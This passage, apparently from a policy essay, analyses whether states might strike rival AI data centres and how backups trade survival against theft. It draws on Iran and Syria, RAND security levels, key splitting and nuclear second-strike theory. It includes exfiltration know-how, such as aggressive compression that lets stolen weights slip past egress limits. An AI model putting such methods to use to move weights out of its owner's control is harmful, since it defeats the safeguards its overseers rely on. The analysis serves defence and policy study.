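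The attack on Syria was more successful. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly complete reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. The reactor hadn't started up yet. The United States had seen much of the same evidence and declined to attack. The CIA was confident that the building was a reactor, but it had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme because it hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium. Israel had much more to lose if the suspicion was right, so a lower *p* was enough to justify an attack. Israel also kept quiet about the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

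Syria cleared away the ruins and never rebuilt the reactor. Much of the expertise was North Korea's, so it survived the attack, but Syria couldn't easily start again alone. The delay has lasted since 2007, though the attack probably didn't cause all of it, because civil war broke out in 2011.

In Iran, by contrast, the attack came long after the programme had begun producing enriched uranium. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium at 60% purity, close to the 90% that weapons designers prefer. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that this would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, by a yardstick of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed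 or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but has never let inspectors see. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

Much of the uranium probably survived. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, believes a little over 200 kilograms of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for almost five bombs. Arab News' *Much of Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium likely to be in Isfahan* (2026) describes the tunnels as the only target that seems to have escaped serious damage. Satellite images from 9 June 2025, four days before the first Israeli strikes, show 18 containers going into one of the tunnels, according to Particle News' *IAEA says most of Iran's highly enriched uranium likely remains at Isfahan* (2026). Soon after the strikes, Grossi said Iran might have moved some of its uranium to a secret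 location. President Trump replied that it was too heavy and dangerous to move, Michigan Public (2025) reports. By October, Grossi thought about 400 kilograms was still at the bombed sites, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that most of it was under rubble.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Trump gave Iran's nuclear ambitions as one of the main reasons, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear chief*. Arab News' *Iran's highly enriched uranium most likely still at Isfahan site* (2026) reported in April that the attacks on Isfahan were less intense this time, and that IAEA head Grossi thought most of the highly enriched uranium was still there. Inspectors haven't been able to check, and NEWSru.co.il's *Глава МАГАТЭ заявил* (2026) reported on 18 November that Grossi couldn't say where the uranium was or what condition it was in. The IAEA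 also doesn't know exactly where an undamaged enrichment plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

Nobody outside Iran can say how long the 2025 strikes delayed its nuclear program. Days after the strikes, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months, and that nobody could undo its knowledge. In July, the Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years. The Jerusalem Post reports that in early 2026 the IAEA couldn't tell whether Iran had stopped enriching. The attackers went back to war only eight months after the first campaign, so they evidently didn't think it had solved the problem.

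Across these cases, attackers did best against large, unfinished buildings and worst against things people could carry away or remember. A cluster partway through a training run resembles Osirak or the Syrian reactor. Finished weights are more like Iran's uranium and expertise, though they would be even harder to eliminate.

### Uranium can be in only one place

An attacker who destroys nine of ten copies of a model leaves the owner with the whole model, and the owner can make nine more copies in an afternoon. By contrast, a country that loses half of its enriched uranium can make only half as many bombs from what is left. Iran could replace lost uranium only by enriching more, which takes a plant and a lot of time.

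Moving uranium is also riskier than copying a model's weights. A satellite can photograph the containers, and once the uranium has left its old site, the owner depends entirely on the new one. The owner of a model can send a copy abroad and leave the original in place, so a spy who checks the data centre afterwards will find nothing missing.

Expertise is more like model weights, because people can teach a skill without losing it. But training a nuclear engineer takes years, and an attacker can kill many of the most experienced people in a few nights, as Israel tried to do in Iran.

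The deadlines also differ. Israel could watch the reactors being built and knew roughly when they would start. It could still have destroyed them after start-up, but that would have contaminated the surroundings. The deadline for stopping a model may pass unnoticed, and a strike on the data centre after that would be too late.

Other differences favour the attacker. Enriched uranium keeps for millions of years, while a stored model becomes outdated. A country that already has uranium at 60% purity could enrich it to weapons grade in a small hidden plant, whereas the owner of a model needs many chips to get the full benefit, which an attacker can still target. Powell's article gives a separate reason for war that could apply here. A state may fight if it expects to spend more on holding off a threat indefinitely than on trying to remove it.

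### Why states may still hold back

Fear of escalation raises *C*. Mueller points out that crippling America's AI industry would take a large attack, not a few strikes that killed hardly anyone, and a large attack could bring nuclear retaliation. The same is true of an attack on China. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If so, *s* is low even before there are any backups.

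Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the rest of a country's economic and military power, so the victim might mistake a limited strike for the start of a larger attack. Missile attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are also far outside what governments now consider acceptable, although Delaney notes that ideas about strategy can change quickly, as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

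Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed them. The United States didn't attack China, even before it had a bomb. These cases are therefore weak evidence that anyone would bomb data centres in a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads, and stronger evidence that *C* matters.

A state that expects to catch up quickly has less to lose from a rival's success, which lowers *L*. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans develop the most advanced AI first, learn from them, and put the technology to better use. Spying on American laboratories would serve that plan better than attacking them, which would spoil it. Stealing a finished model could bring China much of what a strike was meant to protect. Delaney agrees that China may count on catching up quickly, despite its shortage of chips. Russia may have more reason to attack, because it has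 little hope of competing in AI.

A leading state could also advance in such small steps that no single step seems to justify an attack. Delaney lists this as a reason for restraint but replies, as Hendrycks and Khoja do, that a red line doesn't have to be exact to deter.

Leaders may not believe that so much is at stake. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Fearon, whose model explains preventive war, argues in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that even very advanced AI won't let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give up anything vital. If so, Powell's Δ is too small to be worth a war between nuclear powers. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological weapons, a danger that a strike on a government's data centre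 would do little to reduce.

Mueller expects leaders' beliefs about AI to affect stability more than the actual pace of progress, and advises the leading country not to exaggerate how much AI will help its armed forces. But companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate because it attracts investors, and they influence opinion more than the American government does. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Persuading leaders that AI will transform the world may make war more likely, but keeping quiet leaves those leaders unprepared.

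In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) looked at three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent another state's. Backups could strengthen that tendency. A country that already has an advanced model, with copies in many places, can't lose it to a counter-attack on its data centres, while a rival's model that is still in training is much easier to stop.

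Most of the reasons for holding back would also be weaker if the two countries were already at war. Delaney thinks that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish during a war over Taiwan, and Mueller notes that either side might then attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken the rival country. Both countries would already have accepted many of the losses and risks that *C* represents, so even a strike with a low chance of success could look worthwhile.

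## Why every extra copy is also a target for theft

A state that can't destroy a rival's model may still be able to steal it. Unlike a missile strike, theft may never be noticed by the owner, because the original file stays in place. Theft is also easier than sabotage in one respect, because it requires reaching only one copy of the model rather than all of them.

### The odds that one copy leaks

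Suppose thieves have a probability *p* of stealing the copy at any one site within a year, and that the outcomes at different sites are independent. Each copy stays safe for the year with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* copies stay safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

P(theft) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, thieves have about a 10% chance of getting the model within a year with five copies, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. The table lists these figures alongside the model's chance of surviving an attack that destroys each copy with a probability of 0.8, as in the earlier example.

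| Copies | Chance the model survives an attack | Chance of a theft within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 64% |

One copy is enough for either the owner or a thief, so each extra copy raises both the chance that at least one survives and the chance that at least one is stolen. The gain in survival soon becomes small, but the risk of theft keeps rising. Going from ten copies to fifty raises the chance of survival by about 11 percentage points and the chance of theft by about 45.

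Thieves can try every year, while an all-out attack may never come. Suppose the owner thinks losing the model and having a rival steal it are equally bad. If an attack this year is certain, the owner does best with twelve copies, which leave a 7% chance of losing the model and a 22% chance of theft. If the chance of an attack is only 10%, the owner does best with a single copy. So ideally, the owner would keep very few copies in peacetime and make more when an attack looks likely.

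Thieves also keep what they steal, so the risk adds up over time. If each of ten copies has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, thieves have a 64% chance of getting at least one within five years. However, a model stolen in its fifth year will usually be out of date.

Nobody knows whether 2% is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but a careful thief leaves little evidence, and a company that discovers a theft may not announce it. Leaks are easier to document. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted it online about a week later. In early 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online,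 and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both files apparently came from copies that the developers had given to other people, not from break-ins at the developers.

Sites also differ in security, and the least secure one can add more risk than all the others combined. If nine well-guarded sites each have a 0.5% risk of theft, thieves have about a 4% chance of getting the weights from at least one of them. Adding one poorly guarded site with a 10% risk raises this to 14%. RAND points out that thieves can still get the weights from a less secure copy even if the owner's security is otherwise comprehensive.

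The assumption of independence fails here as it did for survival. If every site runs the same software, one flaw may let a thief into all of them. A shared weakness is terrible for an owner who is counting on one copy to survive, but a thief who has robbed one site gains nothing by robbing another. For a given *p*, the theft formula therefore somewhat exaggerates the danger of adding copies of the same kind.

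### The five security levels

Most discussions of protecting weights use five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from RAND's 2024 study. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined each level by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers to stop | Examples of what the study asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and a record of who opens the weights |
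| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; a way to block copies that break the rules, or regular searches for them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A small number of centrally managed locations; at most 20 people able to copy the weights |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading states | Dedicated machines, with hardware that limits how much data can leave |
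| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, or sealed devices that never release the weights |

The advice to limit and centralize copies starts at SL2, where the study recommends keeping the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. Researchers may still make untracked copies inside the company's network under this level. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each new copy. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for any developer.

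The study allows multiple copies, however, as long as the owner controls each one. SL3 allows separate copies for training, research and production, and the sealed devices in SL5 would have to exist in large numbers to serve customers.

The study also considers only secrecy, not availability, and at SL5 it puts security well ahead of keeping the system running. An owner who fears missile strikes as well as spies therefore has to weigh its advice on copies against the survival figures in the table above.

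### Standards and practice in 2026

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to turn SL5 into practical rules. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. It is meant to let laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft considers an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main example of a target is a laboratory close to automating its own research.

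The draft would put weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines, each in a single building, with very limited connections to the outside. To move more data than the connection allows, someone has to carry it out on an encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues admit that these restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Such training would otherwise leave the owner with copies in several places.

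An owner with one enclave would keep its model in a single well-guarded building, which would make the model easier to destroy with missiles. The draft permits more than one enclave and lists availability among its aims, so an owner could follow it and still have backups. But the owner couldn't send out copies over the network in fifteen minutes when a crisis begins. People would have to approve the copies, load them onto drives and transport them by road. Strict security against theft therefore tends to keep the window for denial open longer, and the owner has to plan its wartime backups in peacetime.

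As far as outsiders can tell, AI labs' security falls well short of SL5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. It adds that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how much data could leave the systems holding its weights and to require two people to authorize access. It aimed these measures mainly at attackers other than the most capable states.

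Some security commitments are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promised to adopt measures based on RAND's advice if its models proved good at certain dangerous tasks. The measures would make theft extremely difficult for criminals and "eventually" for states. The review scored the developer zero for measurable security targets.

### How compression helps thieves

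A thief has to get the weights out of the building, and the size of the file makes that harder. RAND suggests that at SL4 the hardware should limit the data leaving each year to, say, 5% of the size of the weights. At that rate, a thief would need twenty years to send out the whole file.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed much further than engineers had assumed. Developers normally compress a model only as far as they can while still running it efficiently, but a thief can accept a badly damaged file and use some computing power to repair it later. The paper estimates that this approach can shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. In its model of a theft, the time needed to steal the weights falls from months to days.

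By the same arithmetic, the twenty-year theft at SL4 would take fifteen months if the file were 16 times smaller, and about ten weeks if it were 100 times smaller. RAND had partly allowed for this by advising owners to set such limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. A quicker theft also gives guards less time to notice it. If they have a 1% chance each day of detecting a theft in progress, a thief who needs six months succeeds about 16% of the time, and one who needs five days succeeds about 95% of the time.

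The evidence about frontier models is indirect, because the main experiments used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. After being compressed to a sixteenth of its original size and retrained, the smaller model scored 54.9% on a standard exam, down from 56.5%. The larger one was compressed less but fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2%, although Brown and colleagues gave it far less retraining. They suspect that bigger models are easier to compress. But for the biggest model they examined, they measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals, and didn't run full tests of its abilities.

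Brown and colleagues also tried several defences and were most impressed by watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that record a copy's source and date. An owner with twenty copies could mark each one differently and find out which site had leaked. The marks survived further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove them. A watermark may also help a government decide whom to blame, though it can't get the model back.

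### Offline archives and encrypted copies

Some copies can be kept safer than others. Hackers abroad can't reach a backup on an unplugged drive in a guarded vault, though such a backup is useless for serving customers. Suppose the owner keeps two copies on live systems, each with a 2% risk of theft a year, and eight in vaults, each with a 0.1% risk. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then under 5%, compared with 18% for ten live copies. The owner does have to keep the vaults guarded and have someone check the drives from time to time, because old drives fail.

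Encryption can reduce the risk further by scrambling a file so that nobody can read it without a key, a short secret number. RAND asks for keys of at least 256 bits at SL2 and above. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes but has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for anyone to try. An owner can therefore keep encrypted copies in rented storage in a dozen countries, and a thief who takes one without the key gets nothing useful.

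But the owner now has to protect the key from both theft and destruction. If the only copy of the key burns, every encrypted copy of the weights is worthless. Keeping five copies of the key reduces that risk but gives thieves five places to look, and 32 bytes are much easier to smuggle out than a terabyte. RAND's rules for SL5 favour secrecy. They forbid any alternative way of recovering a key, so an owner who loses it loses the data permanently. That makes sense as a defence against spies, but it is risky for an owner who expects bombing.

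### Splitting the key

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a much better compromise. His method splits a key into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can restore it, while two holders together learn nothing about it.

The method relies on the fact that three points fix a parabola. The owner picks a random parabola whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each holder a different point on it. If the secret is 7, the owner might pick

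*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

The five holders receive the parabola's values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three of them can reconstruct the parabola and calculate its value at zero. With the values at 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders can't do this, because for every possible secret there is a parabola that passes through both of their points. Real systems work with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two shares give no information about the secret's size.

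If thieves have a probability *p* of stealing each share within a year, they get the key by stealing three, four or all five of them:

P(key stolen) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four shares, respectively, out of five. With *p* at 2%, the result is about 0.008%, or one chance in 13,000. If an attacker destroys each share with a probability of 0.2, the same kind of sum gives about a 94% chance that at least three of the five survive, which is enough to keep the key. A share is also easier to hide than a data centre, because it can be a slip of paper in a safe.

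| How the owner keeps the key | Chance of theft within a year | Chance the key survives an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One holder has it | 2% | 80% |
| Five holders each have the whole key | 10% | over 99.9% |
| Any two of five shares restore it | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| Any three of five shares restore it | 0.008% | 94% |
| Any three of seven shares restore it | 0.03% | 99.5% |
| All five shares are necessary | 1 in 300 million | 33% |

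The three-of-seven arrangement is much better than a single holder in both columns. Each extra whole copy of the weights lowers the owner's risk from bombing but raises the risk of theft, while splitting the key can reduce both risks.

Splitting the decryption key doesn't remove it as a weak point. Suppose the owner has twenty encrypted copies, each with a 0.8 probability of being destroyed in an attack, and a key split into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. At least one copy survives 99% of the time, but the owner can open it only 93% of the time. Further copies can't raise this above 94%, because they all depend on the same key. An attacker who knows who holds the shares could make the model unusable by destroying three of them, even if every copy survives. Spreading the copies around the world doesn't end the attacker's chance to do this if the shares are all in one city.

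The tiny theft figures also depend heavily on each share being stolen independently. If there is a 1% chance each year that one cause exposes every share, such as a flaw in the software that created them, the yearly risk of theft is about 1% and the 0.008% from independent thefts hardly matters. The holders should therefore work for different organizations, use different equipment and preferably live in different countries, although this makes them slower to assemble in an emergency.

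The risk of theft also grows over time, because a spy agency could steal one share this year and another in three years' time. If each share has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, thieves have a 4.6% chance of collecting at least three over ten years. The owner can reduce this risk by periodically choosing a new parabola with the same secret and giving everyone new shares, because old shares don't combine with new ones. Doing this every year keeps the ten-year risk below 0.1%.

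ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, has run a similar scheme since 2010. Its most important key protects the top level of that system, and five of seven people around the world have to bring their shares to restore the backup. In 2020 a routine ceremony for using the key took place several days late because a safe wouldn't open. A government trying to recover a model during a war would have to allow for delays like that.

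### Copies that are running

Encryption protects a model in storage, but chips have to decrypt the weights before they can calculate with them. Suppose an owner has twenty encrypted archives and three sites that run the model, and each running site has a 2% risk of theft a year. The total risk is about 6% a year, nearly all of it from the running sites.

The running copies that give a model such good odds of surviving a missile strike are also the hardest to guard and the most likely to leak. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising how weights are arranged in a chip's memory, points out that a developer usually trains a model on purpose-built clusters that it controls closely. To serve customers, it spreads the finished model over rented chips and shared data centres in many places, where the weights stay the same through millions of requests.

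The main technical remedy is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip. The experts who spoke to RAND overwhelmingly agreed it was the most promising next step, but the technology wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on a separate processor in the host computer, and chipmakers don't claim to stop a thief who can physically tamper with the hardware. New security features take years to design, so laboratories that want them by 2028 have to negotiate with chipmakers now.

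An owner can reduce the risk of theft by accepting a slower recovery. Restoring service within an hour of an attack requires another site with unencrypted weights already loaded, and each such site is one more target for thieves. An owner that can wait a few days can leave its backups encrypted until the key holders meet. A company with paying customers will usually want the faster recovery. A government that keeps a secret model for a few hundred analysts could manage with one running site and a set of encrypted archives, which would protect it well against both bombing and theft.

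### When the thief is the rival

Theft is a loss to the model's owner, but for a state worried about being attacked, a rival with a stolen copy may be less dangerous than one without. The case for MAIM rests on China's fear that only the United States will have superintelligence, and a stolen copy would ease that fear. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and could stay competitive that way even if its own AI industry fell behind.

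Adam Khoja, commenting on their article, went further and called theft arguably a type of "maiming" attack, since it narrows the gap between the two states. On this view, stealing a model's weights serves the same purpose as wrecking a training run, but does so by helping the rival catch up rather than by holding the leader back. In the earlier example of a missile strike with a 60% chance of success and a cost of 30, the strike stops being worthwhile once a stolen copy cuts the loss the attacker fears from 100 to below 50. This holds even if the owner doesn't know about the theft, because only the would-be attacker needs to feel less threatened.

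Better security could make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Backups remove much of the hope of disruption, and SL5 security would remove the hope of theft. A leading state that invested in both would protect its model very well but leave its rivals with few options short of force.

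How much a stolen copy helps the thief depends on how many chips the thief has and what it wants to use the model for. Any large state can find enough chips to run the model. But if the owner has ten times as many chips as the thief, it can run about ten times as many copies and train the next model sooner. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state like Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. A chip shortage matters less for hacking, where even a small number of running copies is useful.

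The shortage matters most in an intelligence recursion, where a thief that had an equally good model on the day of the theft could be far behind a year later. To keep up, it would have to steal each new model, and each theft could fail. The thief might even see its stolen copy as a reason to bomb the owner's data centres, because it would then have the larger fleet to run the model on.

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, gives more weight to what a thief gains. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said that theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The thief could still fall behind again, but a few years' gain could be enough to get a rival through the period in which it would have been most tempted to strike.

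A thief may also want the methods behind a model. Banerjee thinks that the weights alone reveal little about these methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. It also shows why those techniques are harder to protect than the weights. Weights can sit on a few guarded servers, but a training method exists in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. Better methods would especially help a rival short of chips, because they let it do more with the chips it has. An owner could therefore secure every copy of its weights and still lose much of its lead if its methods were stolen.

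### When the thief is someone else

The argument that theft is stabilizing assumes that a cautious government ends up with the copy, but other thieves would be much worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that people who steal a model don't face the legal and commercial pressures that lead companies to release their models safely. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that thieves could strip out a model's safeguards and pass on the unrestricted version, and that theft between states could intensify the race as well as erase a leader's advantage.

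A terrorist group with such a model gains nothing from reassurance about the balance of power, and it has no data centres that a government could threaten in return. Its shortage of chips offers only modest protection, because renting enough to run one instance of a frontier model is fairly cheap, and a group that wants help with a biological weapon doesn't need to serve millions of users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on AI export controls, cites a July 2026 joint statement on open models that points to one possible check. Most people will run models of this size through specialized cloud companies, which can verify their customers and keep records. This could catch careless criminals, but not a group that has its own machines or a state sheltering it.

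Nevo's main worry is misuse of this kind. It is little comfort then that the thief's copy has fallen behind the frontier.

Theft by a government can lead to theft by others. For example, America's National Security Agency kept a hacking tool called EternalBlue secret for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within three months, North Korean hackers had used it in the WannaCry attack and Russian hackers had used it in NotPetya, the malware that wiped Maersk's network. If China stole an American model, the number of copies in the theft formula would include every Chinese copy, and the United States could neither count those copies nor improve their security.

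Whether theft lowers the danger of war therefore depends on what the rival fears. Holding a copy gives a state much less reason to fear domination by a rival with similar computing power, but it doesn't reassure a state that fears an AI escaping its makers' control, because two governments might now lose control of it. An owner also can't choose who steals its model. If it wanted a rival to have a copy for the sake of stability, it would do better to hand one over under agreed conditions than to leave the weights poorly guarded.

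## How far the comparison with second-strike nuclear forces holds

In the 1950s, nuclear strategists began to ask whether a rival's weapons are more dangerous when they can survive an attack. Many concluded that such weapons make war less likely, provided both sides have them. Backup copies protect an AI model much as submarines protect nuclear missiles, so they might also discourage attacks on AI projects. But "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, draws nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear history and argues that AI projects should stay easy to disable.

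### Why survivable weapons can prevent a war

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputed the common view that hydrogen bombs had made a major war almost impossible. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the United States had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, nobody sane would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would probably never take off. Even at ten separate bases with very strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving, so the chance that any survived would be about one in 100,000.

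Wohlstetter worked at RAND, and *Foreign Affairs* published the essay in January 1959. Its central point is that a state deters an attack with the weapons it would have left afterwards. Wohlstetter lists six hurdles that a force must clear to be a deterrent. The state has to be able to afford the weapons and operate them safely in peacetime. After an attack, enough of them have to survive, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy targets that may be in shelters.

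Spreading bombers over more bases helps them survive, but Wohlstetter thought the costs favoured the attacker. A squadron of heavy bombers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and one $16 million missile might destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender would lose at least ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spent. Submarines were much harder to find and hit. Their weakness was that an enemy could block the order to fire by jamming the radio or destroying the headquarters. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a 1959 memorandum, also states that the control system must survive the attack it is meant to deter.

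Wohlstetter compares two countries with vulnerable forces to gunfighters in a Western, where only the one who shoots first can expect to live. Suppose a country loses 100, in arbitrary units, if it waits and its enemy strikes first. If the enemy's weapons are vulnerable, the country loses only 10 by striking first, because few of those weapons would survive to hit back. It therefore does better to strike if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the enemy is about to. If the enemy's missiles are in submarines, the country still loses 90 by striking first, so it does better to wait unless it is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming.

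Each country therefore benefits when its enemy's weapons are safe, because the enemy has less reason to panic. Secure forces also make it easier to take precautions against accidents. American bombers, for example, would turn back after an alarm unless they received a further order to attack.

### Backup copies as a second-strike force

A stored model has to clear similar hurdles before it is of any use to an owner under attack.

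| What the owner needs | Nuclear missiles | A stored model |
|---|---|---|
| Many sites | Each extra site is expensive | Each extra copy is cheap, but the chips are not |
| Concealment | Submarines hide by staying quiet and moving | A drive in a vault gives off no signal, but somebody knows where it is |
| Command | An order has to get through quickly | Key holders may have days or weeks |
| Ability to use it | The missile carries nearly everything it needs | The owner needs chips, power and engineers |
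| Effect | Can destroy a city within an hour | Depends on the model, and usually takes much longer |

Backup copies are far cheaper to multiply than bombers. Storing a terabyte costs less than $300 a year, while a modern cruise missile costs about $2 million, so the owner can add copies much faster than an attacker can add missiles, even after paying for guards. But the chips, like Wohlstetter's bombers, cost far more than the missiles that could destroy them. At roughly $40,000 a chip, a cluster of 100,000 is worth about $4 billion. Splitting it into 100 sites would still leave $40 million of chips at each, or twenty times the price of a missile.

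Nuclear-armed submarines and backup copies of model weights are both hard to find. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explain why this is true of submarines. An attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and radar barely works underwater. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses a single submarine has failed, just as it has if it misses one copy of a model.

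A drive holding model weights is even harder to detect than a submarine, but a spy can steal the owner's list of where its drives are. Navies avoid this problem because only a few people on board each submarine know exactly where it is. An owner of weights could imitate this by letting each custodian choose a hiding place and tell nobody, but the owner would then have to trust every custodian not to sell the copy.

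Command is easier for a model in one way, since nobody needs to load it within minutes of an attack. But the owner still has to decide who may open a backup if the usual leaders are dead or out of reach. For Britain's nuclear missiles, the prime minister leaves a letter in a safe on each submarine, telling the commander what to do if the government no longer exists. Wohlstetter warns that giving many people control over weapons makes accidents more likely, while for model weights the main danger is theft.

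A backed-up model is most vulnerable when its owner tries to use it, because even a perfect copy cannot run without chips. Suppose there is a 99% chance that at least one copy survives, a 94% chance that the key holders can open it, and a 50% chance that the owner finds enough chips in time. The owner then has only about a 47% chance of having a working model. More copies would barely raise that figure, while a reliable second source of chips could nearly double it.

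### Where a model is unlike a missile

Surviving missiles discourage an attack by making it disastrous for the attacker, while surviving weights mostly discourage it by making it useless. The owner of the weights can retaliate with the missiles and cyberweapons it already has, whether or not its model survives. The model might help plan a cyberattack, but the threat of a slightly better cyberattack some weeks later adds little to the threat of nuclear war.

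Theft also works differently, because someone who steals a model can copy it and leave the owner's version in place, which is impossible with a missile. Weapon designs are a closer match, since their owner also keeps them after a theft. Soviet spies obtained so much of the American bomb's design that the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, much as someone who steals weights still needs chips.

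The most serious difference is that a surviving model can be used to get ahead as well as to hit back. Wohlstetter notes that the early Polaris submarine missiles were too inaccurate to be much use against protected targets. They could threaten Soviet cities but weren't suited to destroying Soviet missiles in a surprise attack, so their survival gave Moscow little extra reason to strike first. The American Trident II, in service since 1990, is both hard to find and accurate enough to destroy missile silos, which is why critics called it destabilizing. A model that can do AI research is more like Trident II, because the backup that preserves it through an attack also preserves its owner's chance of dominating everyone else.

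Rivals may also disagree about how strong a surviving model is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two countries could therefore both go to war expecting to win. A submarine fleet deters partly because the enemy knows roughly what it can do, and an owner that keeps its best model secret gives up that deterrent effect.

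### The case for leaving AI projects vulnerable

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. A country that could shoot down whatever missiles its enemy had left could strike first and expect to survive. Both countries gave up that option by leaving their populations exposed.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply this reasoning to AI. They want states to agree not to fortify large data centres, because even a rumour of fortification could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. They also think fortification would be a poor investment, because building underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site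 during the years of construction. Hendrycks and colleagues do recommend putting large data centres far from cities, to protect bystanders.

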